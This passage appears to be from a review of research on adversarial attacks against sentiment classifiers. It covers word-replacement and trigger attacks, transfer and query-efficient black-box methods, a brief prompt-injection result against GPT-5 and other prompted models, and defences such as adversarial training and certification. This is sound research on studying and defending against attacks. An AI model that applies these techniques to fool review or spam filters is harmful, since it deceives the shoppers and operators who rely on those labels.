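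The first three edits come from Samanta and Mehta. The vampire film's review stays positive after the "whiner" edit only because it ends by calling the film "a good one for all us vampire lovers". In a one-sentence review, the same edit would leave only the insult, and a classifier would be right to switch its label to negative.

The fourth edit, Ebrahimi and colleagues' change to the sarcastic remark about the title *Enigma*, is a real adversarial example. The objection applies most strongly to the last edit, which Morris and colleagues found when they ran Jin and colleagues' attack against BERT. The attack also changed "riveting" to "baffling" in the same sentence. BERT's classification switched from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also call the edited sentence negative.

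### Twenty-three students and 594 changes

The most favourable evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who gave 23 students 20 texts each. Half the texts contained edits, and the students didn't know which. They classified 94.2% of the original texts and 94.8% of the edited ones correctly, so the edits did not lower their accuracy. Liang and colleagues also asked them to mark any place that looked artificially modified. The students marked 240 places, but only 12 of these were among the 594 real edits.

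But the students read encyclopedia entries rather than reviews, and sorted them into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. Liang and colleagues had experimented only with these entries when they first published the figures in April 2017. Small edits are much less likely to change a text's topic than the opinion it expresses. An entry about a stock exchange is still about a company after someone adds the word "historic", whereas the verdict of a review can depend on a single adjective.

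The students' task also did not test whether the edits preserved the meaning. A student could classify an entry correctly and still believe an invented fact, such as the aircraft's film appearance. Liang and colleagues had fitted each edit into its text by hand, and a program's word replacements are unlikely to be as hard to notice.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' human test has the same limitation. Crowd workers classified 600 news articles, half of which had a few altered characters, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. The labels were again topics, and readers can usually reconstruct a misspelled word. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that replacing whole words is much more likely to change the meaning.

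### Why a high similarity score proves little

Samanta and Mehta used spaCy, a language-processing program, to measure how similar each edited review was to its original. They report average scores of 0.9164 with genre keywords and 0.9732 without them, where 1 is the maximum. They take these scores as evidence that the edited reviews keep their meaning, but they did no human study.

The averages cover only successful attacks, so they describe different sets of reviews. Without genre keywords, the attack fooled the classifier on fewer than half as many reviews, and many of those probably needed few edits. Some of the difference between the scores may therefore come from the reviews rather than the keywords. Samanta and Mehta also give no scores for comparison, such as the score for two unrelated reviews or for a review and its exact opposite.

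spaCy's usual method is to average the embeddings of all the words in each text and take the cosine similarity of the two averages. If Samanta and Mehta used it, replacing one word in a 215-word review moves the average by only 1/215 of the difference between the two words' embeddings. Such a small shift hardly affects the score, whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym.

More elaborate measures have trouble with antonyms too. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trace the problem to training. Many embedding models learn by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" often share the same surroundings. Herel and colleagues tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector and which many attacks use as a filter:

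| Compared with "This movie is so good" | Universal Sentence Encoder | Herel and colleagues' encoder |
|---|---|---|
| This movie is so bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| This movie is so tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The standard encoder scores the opposite opinion as slightly closer to the original than a clumsy wording of the same opinion. An attacker who accepts any edit scoring above 0.85 would accept both.

Their own encoder averages the sentence vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled texts, including Yelp reviews and film reviews. Opposite opinions have different labels in these texts, so training pushes the vectors for "good" and "bad" apart. This is a sensible remedy for reviews, but a measure built from sentiment classifiers may share some of the errors of the classifier under attack. If an edit fools both, the filter will reject a valid adversarial example.

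Embedding scores still measure similarity of meaning better than counts of shared words do. In *Elephant in the Room*, HotFlip's edits kept most of the wording of short Yelp reviews but scored only 38.1 out of 100 for similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Crowd workers also judged the edited reviews to be poor paraphrases. Jin and colleagues' attack scored 84.1, partly because it uses the same encoder to choose its edits.

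### What remains under strict limits

If many successful edits change the meaning, stricter limits should make success rarer. HotFlip gives an early indication of this. With limits on embeddings and parts of speech, it had a 2% success rate on SST and produced only 41 adversarial examples, each with one or two replacements. Some are convincing, such as replacing "pleasing" with "satisfying" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples are too scarce to be much of a threat to a word-level classifier.

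HotFlip was far more effective in the *Elephant in the Room* comparison without such limits, probably in large part because it made replacements that a reader would not accept.

Morris and colleagues tested this idea on two attacks that replace words with synonyms without using gradients. One was the attack of Jin and colleagues. The other came from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which reports that people classified its edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues suspected that the word "similar" had led people to answer generously, since two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they contradict each other. They therefore asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The attack of Jin and colleagues averaged 3.28 and the other 2.70, both well below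 4 ("agree").

They then tightened the attack of Jin and colleagues, with BERT as the target. A replacement now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, up from 0.5, and the whole text needed a similarity score of at least 0.98. A grammar checker rejected edits that introduced errors.

| Collection | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
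|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on individual words caused most of the drop in the success rate. With only that limit removed, the rate rose again to 87.1% on IMDB, 74.6% on Yelp and 52.9% on MR. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

A threshold of 0.9 also excludes many harmless synonyms, so some of the lost attacks would have satisfied a reader, and the fall in success does not measure how many of the original edits were bad. Strict limits make adversarial examples rare but do not eliminate them. One surviving edit changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which made BERT label the sentence positive.

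### How many attacks readers accept

Herel and colleagues avoided the problem of thresholds by having five annotators with excellent English rate how similar in meaning the edited texts were to their originals, on a scale from 1 to 4. An attack counted as a real success if it fooled the classifier and the average rating was at least 2.5. The classifier was RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT, and each estimate is based on 100 rated pairs.

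| Attack of Jin and colleagues, filtered by | MR, before and after human check | Yelp, before and after human check |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 96.4%, 41.5% | 90.5%, 7.2% |
| Herel and colleagues' encoder | 89.0%, 61.4% | 87.4%, 36.7% |

Fewer than half of the successful attacks on MR and about one in twelve on Yelp passed the usual filter. The greater length of Yelp reviews may explain the difference. The attack changed 13% of the words in MR sentences and 11% in Yelp reviews, or about 3 words in an average MR sentence and 16 in an average Yelp review. If each replacement had a 90% chance of being harmless, all 3 would be harmless 73% of the time, but all 16 only 19% of the time.

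These figures concern meaning, and the share of reviews that keep their sentiment could be much higher, since a Yelp review with a garbled description of the food may still be an obvious complaint. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured all three standards in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a survey of 378 people. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Participants labelled the sentiment of edited and untouched texts and said whether a computer had altered them. Later, they saw some edited texts beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had been kept.

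Participants gave 71.86% of the edited texts the original label, compared with 88.78% of the untouched ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the remaining 28% as edits that changed readers' understanding, but readers also disagreed with the label of 11% of untouched texts. The edits themselves account for only about 17 points. The average also hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Original sentiment recognised | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of being altered |
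|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the 2018 attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |
| None | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Jin and colleagues' attack largely meets the sentiment standard, since its sentiment figure is not significantly lower than that of untouched texts. It fails the other two standards because readers gave its edits a middling rating for meaning and found most of them suspicious.

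CLARE and the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan do far worse on sentiment, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Readers were slightly less suspicious of these edits than of those by Jin and colleagues, which suggests that fluent wording can hide a change of opinion.

Participants who suspected a text found 45% of its altered words, while Liang and colleagues' students located 2% of the changes. The comparison isn't exact, because the 45% leaves out altered texts that nobody suspected, and participants knew from the survey that a program might have replaced words. Even so, automatic replacements seem much easier to spot than careful edits by hand.

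The survey did not cover insertion or deletion. *Elephant in the Room* did show people edits made by HotFlip, but only replacements. Some evidence on deletion comes from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which replaced and removed words in texts from a misinformation task. Human judges found that 7% of the edited texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The paper attributes the changed meanings mainly to a language model's replacements and the nonsense largely to removed words. Nearly all of these attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist them, which may have forced more drastic edits than an ordinary sentiment classifier would.

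Readers still often misjudge the sentiment of short reviews edited by recent synonym attacks. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared five attacks that use only BERT's predicted label. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 edited texts from each attack on each collection. Their labels matched the originals for 62.8 to 70.4% of MR sentences, depending on the attack, and for 64.4 to 90.6% of IMDB reviews. Guo and colleagues' own attack did best on both collections, replacing about 12% of the words in MR sentences and 4% in IMDB reviews.

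A few bad replacements rarely reverse the opinion in a long review, because many other sentences express it. The MR figures are harder to interpret, because the volunteers did not label the unedited sentences, some of which are ambiguous too. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a large language model, as a judge. It labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, but at most 66.2% of the edited ones. The edits may have changed the sentiment or fooled GPT-4o, so a model's labels cannot replace a reader's here.

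### What a spammer needs

An attacker might reply that most of these tests are too demanding. Liang and colleagues' spammer does not care whether every sentence keeps its meaning, and neither does someone who posts a fake complaint. Shoppers never see an earlier version, so the text only has to leave them with a bad opinion of the product. By that standard, the invented facts and softened criticisms in many edited reviews are not a problem.

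Altered text needs to look natural in only some of these cases. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally shared document. These readers know that someone has altered it to evade detection, and don't mind as long as they can read it. But Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward wording can make a phishing email fail even if it gets past the filter. Shoppers may similarly distrust a review that sounds machine-written.

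The reply holds for edits that preserve the sentiment, including most of those by Jin and colleagues in the survey, but not for edits that reverse it. If readers recognise the intended opinion only 55% of the time, shoppers will often read a fake complaint as praise, and in those cases the classifier is correct to label it positive.

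## Models whose gradients are hidden, and large language models

A spammer or a writer of fake reviews usually has only black-box access to the classifier. Singla and colleagues cite Google's Cloud Natural Language service, which returns sentiment scores but keeps its training data private. In 2018, *TextBugger* listed the need for white-box access as a practical limit of earlier attacks. Without white-box access, an attacker can compute gradients on a different model and hope that the edits also fool the target, or estimate each word's influence from the target's outputs.

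### Borrowing another model's gradients

A substitute model is a classifier that the attacker trains to perform the same task as the target. The attacker computes input gradients on the substitute, edits a review until the substitute mislabels it, then submits the edited review to the target. If the target also mislabels it, the edit has transferred.

An edit that only just fools the substitute may not fool the target. Suppose the substitute gives a review log-odds of 2.0 for the positive label and the target gives it 3.0. Edits that lower the substitute's log-odds by 2.5 change its label. If the same edits lower the target's log-odds by 2.0, the target still labels the review positive, with a probability of 73%. An attacker who can't check the target's output should therefore keep editing until the substitute gives the wrong label with high confidence, which requires more changes to the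 text.

Singla and colleagues tested how well triggers transfer between two bidirectional LSTMs that classified SST sentences. They searched for triggers on an LSTM with word2vec embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and then tried them on one with ELMo embeddings. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the trigger.

| Trigger | Sentences | Network used for the search | Network with ELMo embeddings |
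|---|---|---|---|
| useless endurance useless | Positive | 93.6% → 9.6% | 86.2% → 32% |
| compassionately hickenlooper gaghan | Negative | 80.3% → 8.1% | 86.9% → 35% |

The success rate was about 90% on the first network and 60 to 63% on the second, whose gradients the search never used. It is not surprising that "useless" transferred, since it is an opinion word, but the surnames in the other trigger are more worrying.

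Some transferred attacks have even higher success rates. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports 97.9% on IMDB against a BERT classifier protected by the SHIELD defence. The classifier was 88.0% accurate without an attack.

### Why edits transfer

Gradients can't transfer between models with different embeddings, because a shift in one model's vectors has no meaning in the other's. The two models share only the words, so an edit transfers if both respond to the same words in a similar way, which is likely if they were trained on the same or similar reviews. Any network trained on the SST sentences could learn the link between "gaghan" and praise, whatever its design.

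Singla and colleagues' experiments on sentence pairs support this explanation. "Nobody" is the word that the training data most strongly associates with contradiction. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, it cut both networks' accuracy from about 90% to below 0.2%. "Orangutan" transferred far less well. On pairs labelled "neutral", it lowered accuracy to 12% on the network used for the search but only to 75% on the other, so its effect probably depended on something that only the first network had learned.

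Shared embeddings are another likely cause. Li and colleagues found that ready-made embeddings made some classifiers much more vulnerable to triggers, and many developers use the same ones.

### A dictionary of replacements

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can rank the words by occlusion, which often works as well as a gradient ranking. The drawback is the number of runs, since an operator may notice an account that submits hundreds of versions of one review. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, do most of the work in advance:

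1. Choose 200 frequent words from the IMDB reviews, leaving out names and very common words such as "the".
2. For each word, attack 100 reviews that contain it with a modified version of Jin and colleagues' method, and record the replacements that change the label.
3. Give every replacement a score based on how much it lowers the probability of the correct label, how much weight it has in a simple linear imitation of the classifier, how often it has succeeded, and how well it preserves the meaning.
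4. To attack a new review, apply the highest-scoring replacements until the label changes, then undo any that turn out to be unnecessary.

(The printed formula subtracts the change in similarity, which would reward replacements that distort the meaning. The accompanying explanation describes the opposite.)

The dictionary has separate lists for positive and negative reviews. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review negative, but the reverse replacement doesn't reliably make it label a negative review positive.

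The target was a BERT model fine-tuned on only 1,000 IMDB reviews. Enhos and colleagues don't give its accuracy before the attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Runs per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 55.3% | 3.0% | 805 |
| Jin and colleagues | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| Dictionary built on the target | 98.5% | 5.4% | 29 |
| Dictionary built on a similar model | 97.7% | 5.0% | 31 |

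The last row is the most relevant to an outsider, because the run counts leave out the preparation. The procedure calls for 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words, or two million attacks. The target's operator would be very likely to notice that many, but an attacker can run them on a substitute model without the operator seeing them. The transferred dictionary's success rate rose to 99.3% after another 2,000 practice attacks on the target to adjust the scores. The practice reviews came from the same test set as the reviews used to measure success, so the two groups may overlap.

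Replacements from a dictionary built on BERT also fooled a convolutional network 96.8% of the time and a recurrent network 96.4% of the time, with about 35 runs per success. The best replacements for a given word differed between the three models, but the attacker can try up to 30 replacements per review, and a good one is often enough even if it isn't the best.

Five English teachers labeled the edited texts with their original sentiment 95.6% of the time on average. They rated the similarity in meaning at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the wording clunky or unnatural. The near-perfect success rates may be partly due to the small training set, which could have left this BERT model unusually easy to fool.

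### Measuring sensitivity across a whole collection

Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, also collect information about words in advance, but need neither gradients nor correct labels. Their program replaces a word with others that a language model considers likely in the same place, and checks whether the classifier's label changes. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many options, to decide which words to test next. After each test, it updates the word's sensitivity G:

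new G = (N × old G + L) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of earlier tests and L is 1 if a replacement changed the label and 0 if none did. A word with a sensitivity of 0.5 after four tests rises to 0.6 if the fifth changes a label.

On tweets about airlines, "Newark" scored 0.04 and "Jeremy" 0.09, while "exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76, as a reader would expect. But the meaningless user name "@MZ0ql9" scored 0.93. The user name may have influenced the classifier, or the language model may have replaced it with words that express an opinion. An attacker who relies on such scores could therefore waste edits on words that had little influence.

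### One changed word

An insider with white-box access could also compute a list of the most harmful words and pass it on. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) studied how much damage such a list could do. They defined a word's flip capability, κ, as the share of correctly labelled sentences that the classifier mislabels when that word replaces a single word at any position. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary.

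Testing every word at every position on MR sentences took 115 hours on a GPU. For BERT, ρ was 83.8%, so the average word could change the label of 16.2% of the sentences. Ninety-five per cent of words could each change the label of at least 12.4% of sentences, and the most harmful 0.1% could each change as many as 49.4%. These figures include replacements regardless of their effect on meaning, even those that remove the opinion.

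The gradient makes the search much faster. The attacker puts a mask token at position k and estimates

log p(y | w at k) ≈ log p(y | mask at k) + (e_w − e_mask) · ∇ log p(y | mask at k)

where y is the correct label, w is a vocabulary word and e stands for an embedding. This is HotFlip's estimate with a mask as the starting point instead of the original word. It needs a separate gradient for each position, and the attacker runs the classifier only on the most promising replacements.

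Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues attack a classifier with the 50 words that have the highest κ. They try these words at different positions in a sentence and choose the version that changes the label while being most fluent and most similar to the original. Anyone who has the list needs only the classifier's labels to do this. An edit counts as a success only if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives it a similarity above 0.8.

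| Classifier | Collection | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate with one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 87.7% | 93.5% |
| BERT | SST-2 | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | MR | 85.9% | 73.2% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 78.7% | 85.1% |

The similarity limit does little to stop edits that reverse a sentence's sentiment, because the encoder also gives high similarity scores to sentences with opposite opinions. But annotators judged that 93% of the edited MR sentences kept their original label, compared with 69% for Jin and colleagues' attack. If the sentences they judged were typical, a single replacement can fool BERT without changing the true label for about 87% of the MR sentences that BERT labels correctly.

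Attacks that may change several words often succeed by changing only one. CLARE fooled BERT on 90.0% of MR sentences, and 66.2% of its successful edits changed a single word, so single-word edits fooled BERT on 60% of all the sentences. The corresponding share for Jin and colleagues' attack is 36%.

### When the target returns only a label

When a classifier returns only a label, without probabilities, hiding one word usually gives no information because the label stays the same. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that should keep the label the same at least 85% of the time, even when other words are masked. It builds up this set by masking random words and counting how often the label stays the same. It then replaces the words in the set with embedding-based synonyms.

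In the sentence "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the program selects "hard" and "resist". The two words express praise only in combination, so a method that scores words separately could miss them. A competing method selects "even" and "it" from the same review.

The attacker could run the target classifier only 100 times per text. The table gives each fine-tuned classifier's accuracy before the attack, followed by the attack's success rate. Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from Alibaba, and the version used here has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for BERT.

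| Classifier | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.6%, 16.8% | 92.2%, 18.6% | 78.0%, 50.6% | 87.8%, 37.8% |
| BERT | 96.5%, 9.7% | 94.2%, 15.5% | 85.0%, 47.5% | 98.6%, 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 98.3%, 3.9% | 97.1%, 6.5% | 97.0%, 32.1% | 95.8%, 29.6% |

The success rates on Yelp are low partly because the attack was limited to 100 runs, too few to test each word even once in reviews that average 133 words. Choosing the pivot words well helped only moderately. Choosing them at random lowered the success rate against the LSTM from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR.

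Qwen2.5 was harder to fool than BERT on all four collections, though by only one point on SST-2. The MR and SST-2 results need caution because some of the original accuracies look too high. DistilBERT scored 97.6% on MR in the same study, almost 13 points more than BERT. Some test sentences may have been in the training data, which can easily happen with these two collections because SST reuses the MR sentences.

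### The effect of model size

The weights of Qwen2.5 are public, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate its gradients. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used such open models to test whether larger classifiers are harder to attack. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 IMDB reviews, then added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each test review.

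The search resembles the one for triggers but produces a separate sequence for every review. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each of the ten tokens, then tries 128 single-token changes from these shortlists and keeps the best. On IMDB, the attacker had ten rounds.

The trend was clearest in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same general text and differing mainly in size. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest version, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. Without an attack, the smallest was at least 86.1% accurate and the largest at least 95.5%.

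Larger Qwen2.5 models also seemed to resist the attack better on IMDB, but size made less difference. The versions tested had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and both the smallest and the largest were at least 95% accurate before the attack. Howe and colleagues suspect that size matters less for Qwen2.5 because it was trained on a huge amount of text, much of it written by larger models. Size did not always help Pythia either. When the task was to detect spam in a collection of emails, increasing the model from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. Giving the attacker more rounds steadily raised the success rate for models of every size.

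The added tokens are conspicuous. One variant, which inserts them near the end of the text, put "NuclotechnologyWHAT" in the middle of a sentence in a glowing review of *Mr. Bean*. The original opinion remains clear, so these are adversarial examples, but they show little about edits meant to go unnoticed by readers. Howe and colleagues cite one study in which larger models resisted word replacements somewhat better. No published study appears to compare model sizes on gradient-guided deletion or replacement of words in reviews.

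### Prompted models

Using prompts instead of training on labelled examples did not make the small models in Liang, Xiao and colleagues' experiment more robust, even though prompted models have had less opportunity to learn the quirks of a particular collection of reviews. The researchers told each model to answer 0 for negative and 1 for positive, and again allowed 100 runs per text. The table gives accuracy before the attack and then the attack's success rate.

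| Prompted model | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 81.7%, 39.8% | 79.7%, 34.9% | 71.5%, 62.2% | 61.0%, 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 89.0%, 16.1% | 88.5%, 21.8% | 79.7%, 44.1% | 85.3%, 52.6% |

The fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 started from the same model as the prompted version, so the two can be compared directly. On Yelp, the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against the prompted version and 3.9% against the fine-tuned one. The prompted version was less accurate, so it probably assigned many labels with lower confidence and was easier to fool. Gemma's accuracy on SST-2 was only 11 percentage points better than guessing, so the attack's success rate there is hard to interpret.

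Evidence on larger prompted models comes from attacks in which a language model rewrites the text. Pandey and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B this way and found that adding their sensitivity scores to the prompts raised the success rate by 13.61%. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used GPT-4o to write adversarial texts and tested them on Llama-3-70B. The texts fooled Llama-3-70B about as consistently as similar attacks had fooled GPT-4o, so attacks also transfer between large models from different companies. Neither attack uses gradients, and a rewritten text can differ from the original by much more than a few words.

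No published study seems to have measured gradient-guided word edits on the leading language models of 2026. The nearest figures for a newer model concern prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction to the model inside the text. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured how this affects sentiment classification by models that received no worked examples:

| Prompted model | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack |
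|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 73.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model without prompt injection and the least accurate with it, so newer models aren't necessarily more robust. But prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, not its associations between words and sentiment, so GPT-5 could still be hard to fool by changing an adjective.

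## Making classifiers resist these edits

The owner of a classifier can train it on edited reviews, limit how much a replacement can change its output, or screen out edited reviews before relying on its labels. A fair test of any defence lets the attacker search for new edits that get past it, since these may succeed where old edits fail. Some of the experiments don't include such a test.

### Retraining on edited reviews

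Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. To do this, Samanta and Mehta edited the IMDB training reviews with their combined attack and retrained the network on the results. They then measured its accuracy on original and edited test reviews. The table gives the accuracy before and after retraining.

| Program that made the edits | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
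|---|---|---|
| Theirs, with genre keywords | 74.53% → 78.00% | 32.55% → 78.46% |
| Theirs, without genre keywords | 74.53% → 78.81% | 57.31% → 78.21% |
| TextFool | 74.53% → 68.14% | 74.13% → 68.08% |

Samanta and Mehta conclude that the retrained network generalises well, because it does about equally well on original and edited reviews. But they don't report running the attack on the retrained network. Retraining changes the parameters and therefore the gradients, which changes how the attack ranks words and chooses replacements. An attacker who ran the program again would produce different edits, and the results don't show how many would succeed.

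The network may also have learned patterns specific to the program's edits. The program puts genre keywords typical of positive reviews into negative ones. After training on many such reviews labeled "negative", the network could treat these keywords as signs of a negative review. This could explain why it did slightly better on the edited reviews than on the originals, but these patterns would give little protection against an attacker with a different word list.

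The effect of retraining on accuracy for ordinary reviews is unclear. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 points after retraining with genre keywords but fell by more than 6 points after retraining on TextFool's edits, and Samanta and Mehta don't explain either change. On their collection of tweets, retraining with their own program lowered accuracy on the original tweets from 63.43% to 61.68%.

### An attack fast enough for training

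If the owner retrains only once, the attacker can always adapt to the new network. A stronger defence is to attack the network repeatedly during training, so that the adversarial examples are based on its current parameters. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make this computationally practical. Its attack saves time by ranking words by gradient and using embedding-based synonyms looked up in advance. A small model checks that the edited text is similar to the original, using a tenth as much memory as the Universal Sentence Encoder.

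Training minimises the average, over the training reviews, of

J(θ, x, y) + α · J(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x is a review, y is its correct label and A(θ, x, y) is the adversarial example that the attack makes from x. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the adversarial example. Yoo and Qi set the weight α to 1, so both count equally. The procedure has four steps:

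1. Train the model on the original reviews for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training set.
2. Shuffle the reviews and attack them one by one, skipping failures, until the successful examples amount to 20% of the training set or the reviews run out.
3. Train for one epoch on the originals and the new examples together.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 twice more, with new examples each time.

Yoo and Qi tested shares between 0 and 100% on IMDB, and 20% gave the most robust model. The table compares BERT after ordinary training with BERT after A2T.

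| Measure | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited reviews | 94.0% → 94.5% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| Accuracy on A2T edits that fooled ordinary BERT | 0% → 94.6% | 0% → 65.9% | 0% → 92.0% |
| Accuracy on Jin and colleagues' edits that fooled ordinary BERT | 0% → 94.0% | 0% → 57.6% | 0% → 87.2% |
| Success rate of a fresh A2T attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
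| Success rate of a fresh attack by Jin and colleagues' method | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |

For each of six attacks, Yoo and Qi selected 1,000 edited examples that had already fooled the ordinary model, so that model scores 0% on them by definition. The A2T model labelled more than 70% of the examples correctly for every attack on IMDB and Yelp, but only 32 to 66% on MR.

In the last row, the A2T model resisted 94% of the old edits by Jin and colleagues' method on IMDB, yet a new search with the same method still succeeded 66% of the time. On MR and Yelp, training with A2T made almost no difference to that attack's success rate. Readers reject many of the attack's edits, so these rates overstate how often the model really errs. Even so, a model's accuracy on old adversarial examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

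A2T trains classifiers on an attack with strict limits on its edits, which may be why it helps less against attacks with looser limits. After this training, the success rate on IMDB fell from 43.8% to 16.5% for an attack that takes replacements from HowNet, but only from 87.5% to 70.9% for one that uses synonyms from WordNet.

Some of the benefit of adversarial training comes from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on reviews machine-translated into German and back, without attacking the model. This lowered the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. Adversarial training with A2T lowered it much further, so attacking the model during training helps beyond adding variety.

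Accuracy on unedited reviews rose slightly, but the gain depends on the quality of the replacements. When Yoo and Qi used BERT to suggest replacements instead, accuracy fell to 93.1% on IMDB and 83.8% on MR. BERT's suggestions can reverse a review's meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" while the label stays "positive", the model is trained on a mislabelled review.

A2T's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Its IMDB training set had 20,000 reviews, so each round needed 4,000 adversarial examples. At the success rate measured on ordinary BERT, that takes about 9,300 attempts. At 6 seconds each, they would take more than 15 hours, although several processors can share the work. Later rounds are slower because the model becomes harder to fool. If only 12.7% of attempts succeed, attacking all 20,000 reviews yields about 2,500 examples.

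An attacker who knows about A2T can try more candidate replacements than were used in training, or use a different kind of edit. Yoo and Qi trained and tested only on replacements, so their results don't show whether the model would resist an inserted clause or a trigger.

### Proving that the label cannot change

Even a fresh attack tests only the edits its search reaches. Certification instead tries to prove that no permitted edit changes the label of a given review. For replacements, the owner first lists the permitted synonyms of each word, and the proof must cover every combination of them. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, the sentence has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible versions, too many to check individually.

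Interval bound propagation represents the edited versions of a review as ranges of numbers instead of handling each version separately. For example, each word in the review "good film" might have an embedding of two numbers, and the classifier's owner might allow "good" to be replaced with "nice" or "decent", and "film" with "movie".

| Permitted words and their embeddings | Range of first number | Range of second number |
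|---|---|---|
| good (1.0, 0.5), nice (0.7, 0.6), decent (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| film (0.5, 0.5), movie (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Suppose that the log-odds of the positive label are

z = 2a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ − 2

where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers for the first word, and b₁ and b₂ are those for the second. For "good film", z is 1.5. All four weights are positive, so z is lowest when every number is at the bottom of its range:

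2 × 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.2

(For a number with a negative weight, the calculation would use the top of its range.) Since 0.2 is above zero, this one calculation proves that the classifier rates all six versions of the review positive.

The method can underestimate the minimum because the ranges include combinations that belong to no word. The calculation used (0.4, 0.5) for the first word, but no permitted word has that embedding. The lowest value that real words can produce is 0.4, for "decent film" or "decent movie". If the constant were −2.3 instead of −2, the real minimum would be 0.1, but the calculated one would be −0.1. The classifier would still label every version positive, but the method could not prove it. In a deep network, the ranges can become looser as they pass through successive layers.

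To obtain more proofs, the owner trains the network to minimise the loss at the worst end of the range. This makes the network less sensitive to replacements but also less accurate. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports a comparison in which this training lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a bidirectional LSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%.

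### Limiting the gradient everywhere

Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper method, the growth bound matrix. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on the derivative of output i with respect to input number j, regardless of sign and for every possible input. It follows that

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

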